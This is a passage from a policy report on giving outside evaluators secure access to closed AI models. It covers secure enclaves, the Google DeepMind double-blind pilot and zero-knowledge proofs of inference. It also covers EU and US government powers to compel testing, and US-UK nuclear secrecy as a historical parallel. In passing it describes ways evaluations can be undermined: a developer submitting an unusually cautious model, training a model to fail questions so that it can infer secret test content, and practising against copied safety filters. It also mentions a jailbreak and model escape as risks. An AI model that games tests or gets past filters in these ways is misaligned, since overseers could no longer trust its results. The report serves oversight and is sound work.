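An interface protects the developer's secrets but not the evaluator's, because the developer can see every query. The evaluator also has to trust that the server ran the right model. Goodfire's work on the internals of OpenAI's models, agreed in November 2026, comes closest to this kind of access for a leading closed model.

### Rooms, laptops and contracts

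Some material, such as a description of how a company monitors its AI agents, is useful to an evaluator only if a person can read it. According to Charnock and colleagues, other industries handle such material with reading rooms on the company's premises, escorts and background checks. A loaned laptop works much like a reading room, because the company controls what the user can open and can log it. METR's six employees inside Anthropic work on company laptops, so this method is in use on leading models.

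These arrangements make it hard to take files away, but visitors can still remember what they saw. The arrangements can also expose the evaluator's secrets. If an evaluator ran a secret test on a laptop the developer controlled, the developer could read the questions.

Contracts can address leaks that locks and laptops cannot prevent. A non-disclosure agreement sets penalties for a leak, and logs of who opened which file help identify the person responsible. Neither helps with an accident that nobody notices. For example, a developer may promise not to store an evaluator's prompts but store them anyway because someone misconfigured a server.

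Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite accidental leaks of test questions as a reason not to rely on contracts alone. They point to a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. That study looked at public tests, so it shows how easily questions get into training data but doesn't measure how often contracts fail.

### How a secure enclave works

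A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Every time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so an operator who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data.

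Users also need to know what software is running inside the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the system calculates its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs a report of these hashes, called an *attestation*. If the source code is public and always compiles to identical files, outsiders can compile it themselves and check their hashes against those in the attestation. If they match, the enclave is running that software and nothing else.

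According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break these guarantees. Users must trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, adds that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. An enclave is therefore much weaker if a capable adversary owns the building it is in.

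### A secret test meets a secret model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). Google wanted to keep the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, secret. The evaluator in one of the two pilots was AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. AVERI had prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes AI tests. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and no model had ever processed them.

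Trask and colleagues, who include staff of all the organisations involved, set out the procedure:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off, but cannot see inside.
2. Each party requests an attestation, checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The request includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
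3. If necessary, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test, with the right format but invented contents. Each can then write code that will work with the other's material.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and any scoring code. The material travels encrypted into the enclave.
5. Each party reads the other's code and approves it. Either can black out trade secrets, but software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
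6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

The pilot fell short of this at the two checking stages. Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to compare hashes.

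Google, which was not supposed to see the questions, also owned the cloud that ran the enclave. An enclave is meant to protect users from a cloud company that might spy on them, but for an evaluator who seriously distrusts the developer, Google's dual role is the pilot's biggest weakness. Renting the enclave from another company would remove much of that weakness.

An enclave also does not show that the developer uploaded the right model, so a dishonest developer could supply an unusually cautious version. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar design in which the signed report can include extra data. If that data included a hash of the weights, an auditor could compare it with a hash of the model on sale, but would still need evidence that customers were getting that model.

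### What the results can give away

Both secrets can also leak through the results. A recipient can learn at most log₂*K* bits from a result with *K* possible values. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 80 billion bits, so an evaluator who receives only the score learns almost nothing about the weights.

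A model's full answers reveal much more, but a paying customer can collect the same kind of material. The developer therefore loses little by releasing the answers, unless the tested version lacks its usual safeguards. Word probabilities and the model's internal activity are more sensitive, for the same reason as in a research interface.

Sending results to the developer can reveal the evaluator's secrets. The model's answers often repeat much of the question, and even a score alone can reveal something about the test. A dishonest developer could train the model to fail any question that mentions a certain virus, then use the drop in its score to estimate how many questions mention it. Limiting the number of runs and rounding the scores both reduce this risk. A score rounded to the nearest five percentage points has only 21 possible values, so it conveys less than 5 bits of information.

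In the Google pilot, only AVERI received the answers, and its staff graded them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. That protects the test well, but Google cannot check the grading. The parties could put an agreed grading program inside the enclave if the answers are simple enough for a program to grade.

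### What the pilots cost

OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software behind the Google pilots, had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute now called AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as a rehearsal with public material. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset for the government's secret test. The enclave was rented from Microsoft, so neither Anthropic nor AISI owned the cloud.

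With everyone on a call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for the run. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of the 28 minutes, or about 4%, and writing and approving it took the rest. A test this small is weak evidence of how much computing a full-scale evaluation would need.

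The 2026 pilots used material that was actually secret, including a set of Singapore's own prompts, which its AI Safety Institute ran on the same Gemini model. Trask and colleagues report no running times or costs for the pilots. They instead cite NVIDIA's 2023 figure of a slowdown of less than 5%. They consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle.

Code review can be expensive. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, a Google cloud system for processing users' data privately. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days on it, which did not include reviewing the underlying confidential-computing platform. A small non-profit could not pay for that before every test, but it might not have to, since one review can serve many tests as long as the software stays the same.

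Model size is the other limit. The pilot used one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but *AViD Workshop 2026* puts the weights of the most powerful models at several terabytes and considers current enclaves unsuitable for running them at scale. Storing two terabytes would take 25 such chips. Linking that many creates new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. OpenMined listed this as an open problem in 2024, and Trask and colleagues say large clusters are their next step. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data and models, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

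### Proofs that do not rely on hardware

With a cryptographic proof, an evaluator does not have to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that ties the developer to one set of weights. When the model answers a prompt, a program produces a proof that those weights give that answer to that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A *zero-knowledge* proof also reveals nothing about the weights.

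Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation, because a random test will almost always expose a false result. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*, and that each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Doing the multiplication the ordinary way takes a billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and see whether

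*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes about three million steps, and if *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models apply the same idea to every step of the model and work even when the checker never sees *A* or *B*.

Making the proof is the slow part. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still called zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models. That was out of date by November, because Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved runs of a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics chip. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters. The table compares these two systems with zkLLM, a system from 2024. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*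 (2026), and the figure for FlashProve's speed comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make a proof | Size of a proof | Does it hide the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kilobytes | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times as long as running the model | About 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens | No; closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs |
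| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 71–93 times as long as a fast commercial set-up takes to read the prompt | About 19 megabytes | Yes |

By Sable's figures, proving 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. If each question and its answer came to 4,096 tokens, proving a 600-question test would take about 15 hours on one chip and cost about $38. That is affordable for a test of short questions, but the proofs are no help with tasks that take an AI agent hours, because Sable's longest proofs cover only 16,384 tokens and FlashProve's only 1,024.

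Both systems also prove the behaviour of a converted copy of the model that customers normally use. Commercial models run on rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the order of the additions, so the systems convert the model to whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, the copy's first choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, copies of other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their originals. A proof about the copy is therefore good evidence of the original's general ability, but weaker evidence of how the original will answer a particular question.

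Song proposes checking random samples of the computation that the commercial model actually performs. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass the check.

In all of these systems, the developer sees the questions because it needs them to produce the proof. The systems also can't show that the developer never trained on the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs to training, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but proving a 512-token sample took up to 131 seconds. To rule out training on the questions, a developer would have to account for all of its training data, which for a leading model is trillions of tokens.

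Proofs are more promising for showing that the model on sale is the one evaluators tested. An enclave used for a single test cannot show this. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. No published result covers a leading closed model.

### Trusted intermediaries

An intermediary is an organisation that both sides trust to hold their material. It can run a secret test on a secret model without special hardware, and its staff can use judgement where a program cannot. AVERI partly played this role in the Google pilot, where it handled MLCommons's prompts and graded Gemini's answers. An intermediary that holds the weights could also regenerate a sample of the developer's answers and check that they match. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but small differences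 in arithmetic can cause a mismatch even when the developer ran the test honestly.

If an intermediary holds everybody's secrets, one break-in could expose them all. Government institutes are the obvious candidates for the role, because they already test unreleased models and may hold classified tests. But on 1 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published an update on recent security changes to its evaluations and "the work that remains". An intermediary may also have interests of its own, particularly if it is a government or one of the parties pays it.

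An AI model could help give access without revealing secrets. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a model in attested hardware that reads private text from several parties and answers agreed questions about it. A second model, from a different company, monitors and rewords the output. The experiments used public text such as Wikipedia abstracts, so they do not show how well the system would resist a determined attempt to extract a real secret.

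Enclaves and intermediaries could also help developers share safety tools. Someone with a copy of a filter can practise getting past it without limit, but an enclave could hold the filter and run only code that caps the number of attempts. OpenMined has not tried this in its pilots. The table shows which mechanisms suit a tool, a test or a model, and how much the parties have to trust one another.

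| Mechanism | Safety tool | Secret test | Secret model | Trust between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Yes, on the developer's servers | No, the developer sees the queries | Yes, for chosen internals | Moderate; the evaluator relies on the developer to run the right model |
| Supervised room or loaned laptop | Yes, including documents | Only if the evaluator trusts the machine | Yes | Fairly high; people remember what they see |
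| Contracts, vetting and logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | High; they punish leaks but cannot undo them |
| Secure enclave | Possible, but not yet piloted | Yes | Yes, on a small model so far | Low, if both trust the chip manufacturer and neither owns the cloud |
| Cryptographic proof | In principle, to show that a stated filter ran | No, the developer needs the questions | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Low for the result; high for keeping the questions secret |
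| Trusted intermediary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low between the parties, but high in the intermediary |

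## What can governments require developers to hand over?

The European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and open a model to testing, and can fine a developer that refuses. The United States has no such federal law, and federal testers there rely on agreements that developers can decline. Judging by the public record, voluntary arrangements have so far led to more testing of unreleased models than legal powers have. But under a voluntary arrangement, nobody can compel a company that stops cooperating, and in 2026 the American testing centre stopped publishing its findings.

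### The EU's legal powers

The EU's AI Act has rules for *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

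Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify what it wants and set a deadline.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when the documents leave doubt about whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access through the developer's interface or by other suitable technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights or helpful-only models, so a developer could argue that its ordinary interface, with all safeguards on, is enough.

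Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding information, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 91 doesn't oblige the Commission to announce its requests, so the public may not hear of them.

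The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, says what access developers should give outside evaluators. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues point out that it calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what that means. One signatory could offer an evaluator black-box queries and another could open the model's internals, and both could claim to have met the standard. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

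### Agreements with the American centre

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements in addition to those Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing on classified networks, where officials can use questions too sensitive to put on a company's servers, such as those in the government's classified biology benchmark.

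This is deeper access than Article 92 clearly guarantees, and the government obtained it without threatening fines. But a developer can refuse to sign, or can cooperate on one model and not on the next.

### Thirty days for the government

President Trump set out a more detailed voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

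1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will be covered.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
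4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that evaluators get under the EU's code. But the order sets the period at "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer the government less time. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

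The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether officials apply the threshold equally to every company. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a much cruder measure of danger, but it is public.

The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer whose secrets leaked during a review would have to rely on another law or a contract.

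### Is it licensing in practice?

Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The framework that followed is harder to judge because the government has not published it. *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad They Won't Show You What's In* (Masnick, 2026) quotes an Axios report that the White House did not plan to publish it. It also quotes Wired's account of a 4 August briefing where officials gave an overview to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Developers who were not invited had to rely on second-hand accounts to work out their obligations.

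Masnick considers the scheme a worse version of President Biden's 2023 plan. Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump's own order goes further by covering the model itself, but compliance is voluntary.

By October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who can see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question is already in dispute over British testing.

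A voluntary scheme can work like a licence if companies lose enough by refusing. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note that the order sets no penalties for companies that stay out. But they warn that those companies may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting federal cybersecurity resources early and being chosen as trusted partners. The government had also shown in June that it could force models off the market by other means, when it issued an export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

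"Licensing" still overstates what the order requires, because a developer may release a covered model without submitting it. The word also wrongly suggests that the system has published criteria and a way to appeal, as ordinary licensing does. Developers instead have to guess what officials want and how they will respond if they don't get it.

### State laws and the White House Accord

American states have passed binding rules, but these mostly require developers to provide information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework and a report on each major new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report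 safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by also requiring outside audits.

A company can meet a disclosure rule without revealing how it makes decisions. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own separate safety policy. An audit could expose a gap between the two, but only if the auditor may examine the company's practices as well as its documents.

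On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to put in place internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord has no legal force, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

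| Arrangement | What the developer provides | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, information and access to models for testing | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Agreements with the US centre | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | No fine |
| Executive Order 14409 | Covered models, for up to 30 days before partners get them | No fine; possible loss of contracts and partner status |
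| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, model reports and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

### When the tester can also punish

A developer that lets a government test a version of its model without safeguards may be supplying evidence against itself. In the EU, the AI Office can both test models and fine their developers, and RUSI reports that this makes developers reluctant to give it access. The UK's AI Security Institute has no power to punish developers, and they have given it unreleased models since 2024.

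Anthropic's experience in the United States shows why a developer might worry about sharing information with a government. It had cooperated with American testers since 2024, but the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Neither action is known to have followed from a government test, and the June order came after a report by Amazon researchers. Still, a company deciding how much to show officials can't be sure they won't use its test results in a future dispute.

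Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging developers to disclose problems. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI testing body could similarly promise not to pass on problems that a developer disclosed promptly, unless they posed an immediate danger. This promise would be harder to keep than in aviation, because there are so few leading developers that removing a company's name would rarely hide its identity.

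A more basic problem with relying on goodwill is that the companies with the worst results have the most reason to withdraw. Officials who have tested only willing companies know little about the others. Amodei welcomes the Accord but similarly argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

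Legal powers are most useful for guaranteeing a minimum level of access from every company. They are less suited to getting the deepest access, because a developer that is only obeying an order has no reason to mention the version or setting in which its model behaves worst.

### A centre that stopped publishing

Voluntary testing also depends on the government wanting to do it well. The Associated Press account of 8 November 2026 describes the US centre, by then renamed CAISSI, as tiny and without a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

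The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so in this case a company wanted a stronger tester than the government was providing.

The most serious allegation has less evidence behind it. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, and without published reports outsiders cannot tell whether the findings have changed.

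The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Buyers can use those results even if they distrust the government in power. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The need to keep some test results secret can't justify withholding all of them. The British institute also tests models for attack skills and still publishes some of its findings.

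### Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests

In June 2026, Dario Amodei called for the government to treat advanced models like aircraft, with mandatory technical tests and the power to block or reverse a release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). He wanted the tests to cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). The executive order's benchmark covers only cybersecurity.

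The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October was much more cautious about blocking models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if it could foresee the model soon causing damage above $1 billion, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

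This would do much to solve the developers' dilemma, since one body would test the model, another would bring the case and a third would decide. But the threshold for suspension is very high. From what is public about the jailbreak behind the June order, the department probably could not have persuaded a judge to suspend Fable 5. A company that had just been through such a suspension had an obvious interest in that rule. The rival FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

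*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) contains "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the compulsory tests, according to InfoCom. Risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, which matters because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has it. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

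Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. But the October draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who agrees with much of the essay, thinks the draft is better evidence than the essay of what Anthropic wants. He said in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that it was the only federal bill the company had promoted. He proposes writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

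### Would compulsory tests protect the leaders?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, had attacked a similar plan in August. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues, and predicted "pure regulatory capture", in which an industry controls its regulator, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the same complaint about the November essay. He argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write them and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

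Small companies would probably be exempt. Anthropic's June framework, on which the October draft builds, covers only makers of very large models, and only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The burden would be heaviest for challengers just above these thresholds. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 4% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.04% at one earning $50 billion. A challenger with large research spending and few sales would lose an even larger share of its revenue. A government could reduce the largest companies' advantage by charging test fees in proportion to revenue.

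Trump has made nearly the opposite objection, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Those companies would be unlikely to seek protection through tests expensive enough to bankrupt them, though milder tests could still favour them.

Capture could also take the form of tests that are too easy. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". thezvi doubts that a legal duty to test models before release would change much unless failing a test had consequences, because the major developers already test theirs.

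Sacks's warning about queues is worth taking seriously because the American centre has a budget of only $10 million. If that had to pay for compulsory tests of 20 models a year, the centre could spend at most $500,000 on each, with nothing left for other work. Licensed private testers would shorten the queue, but developers could look for the most lenient one, so the government would have to choose the tester or check its work. Either task would need more staff and money than the centre has now.

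## What happened when military technology was withheld from allies?

When the United States stopped sharing its atomic weapons work with Britain in 1946, Britain built its own atomic bomb by 1952 and was testing hydrogen bombs by 1957. In 2009 the United States refused to give its partners in the F-35 fighter program the code that runs the aircraft, and they bought the aircraft anyway. The allies probably responded differently because Britain had the scientists and uranium to build its own bomb, while the F-35 partners had no comparable aircraft of their own and were offered a service that met most of their needs.

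### Britain and the atomic bomb

Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that in 1941 Britain became the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb, and that it showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project. Britain did not have the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans were now reluctant to let British scientists join them.

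The United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Each promised not to use the bomb against others, or tell others about it, without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" would continue after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government.

In November 1945 President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what that meant, as Arneson describes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was entitled to help in restarting them. Truman replied that he had promised to share basic science, not designs for plutonium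 plants.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, enacted that August, created a category of "restricted data", which included everything about making atomic weapons or producing the material for them. Anyone who passed on such data to give a foreign nation an advantage could go to prison for 20 years. The death penalty applied only if the offender intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. The Act made no exception for Britain, although Attlee had objected to the bill on these grounds, according to Truman in *Control of Atomic Weapons*. Churchill believed that the Act had passed because Washington did not know how closely the two countries had worked together, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *Origins of the Draft History*.

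American officials cited two main dangers. Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission that now ran the atomic programme, feared that information would leak from Britain or that an invader would capture British weapons and factories. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how nervous officials became. In the summer of 1948 the commission's staff gave Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist, permission to discuss the basic metallurgy of plutonium at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. When Strauss found out, the acting chairman sent telephone messages and cables across the Atlantic to stop Smith, who had not yet been to Harwell.

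Other officials doubted that secrecy was doing much good. In January 1949 a group from the commission and the State and Defense departments concluded that helping Britain would neither speed up nor delay a Soviet bomb. The group still objected to a British weapons programme because its plants would be exposed to attack, use scarce uranium inefficiently and duplicate American ones. That July, officials told leading senators that there was no secret left to protect, because the British had learned how to make a bomb during the war.

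### What Britain did

The British cabinet's inner circle secretly decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. It decided to build a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, partly to deter the Soviet Union and partly, in Brown's account, to gain some restraining influence over the United States.

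Britain also had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946 it split new ore equally with the United States, which gave Britain far more than it could use while the American programme ran short. Under an agreement of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the bomb was used. In return, the two countries would exchange information in nine areas, none of which was weapons. Arneson acknowledges that the United States then shared less than Britain wanted.

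The Americans made a much better offer in December 1949, three months after they detected the first Soviet test. They would share all their information if Britain limited itself to two reactors, the plants to process their fuel, and research at Harwell. Britain would send its plutonium to the United States and receive finished weapons. The British scientists at the talks thought their country might postpone its own weapons programme but would eventually want one. They took the offer to London, but the talks broke off in February 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist at Harwell, as a Soviet spy.

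The United States then relaxed its restrictions in stages. *Public Law 235* (1951) let it share certain restricted data with the president's approval, and later changes went further.

| Year | What the United States agreed to share | How far Britain had got |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Nine areas of research, excluding weapons | One year into its bomb programme |
| 1951 | Certain restricted data, with the president's approval | One year from its first test |
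| 1954 | Civilian nuclear technology and limited military information | Had tested a bomb and decided to build a hydrogen bomb |
| 1956 | Some of its targeting plans, until the Suez crisis interrupted the talks | Had bombers coming into service |
| 1958 | Information on weapon design | Had tested hydrogen bombs |

The United States gave Britain more access as Britain needed it less. The last step followed the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, which made Americans feel vulnerable. Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, agreed to renew nuclear cooperation, and their governments signed the Mutual Defense Agreement on 3 July 1958. Congress had changed the law to allow weapon designs to be shared, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. When the two countries' experts met, the British knew more than the Americans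 had expected. Britain nevertheless adopted a version of an American hydrogen bomb.

The restriction failed to keep bomb production out of Britain, and it led to the duplication that American officials had complained about. It probably slowed the British programme, since the officials who met in January 1949 thought American help could speed it up, but nobody knows by how much. The United States got the uranium it needed, as much through its bargaining over the ore as through the Act.

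Britain had reasons besides the Act to build its own bomb. In 1941 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, warned against leaving the work to the Americans, because he did not want to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. In September 1945, almost a year before Congress passed the Act, Britain drew up contingency plans for producing plutonium. Brown concludes that Britain acted out of fear of the Soviet Union, distrust of the United States and a wish to remain a great power. Better treatment might have removed the distrust, but not the other two motives.

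### Did the spies justify the cut-off?

The best defence of the American policy is that British security was bad. A Soviet spy ring in Canada became public in February 1946, while Congress was debating the Act. The British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had worked at the wartime laboratory in Montreal, went to prison as a result. Fuchs had passed on what he learned at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. Brown thinks this largely explains how the Soviet Union could test a bomb in 1949. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected in 1951.

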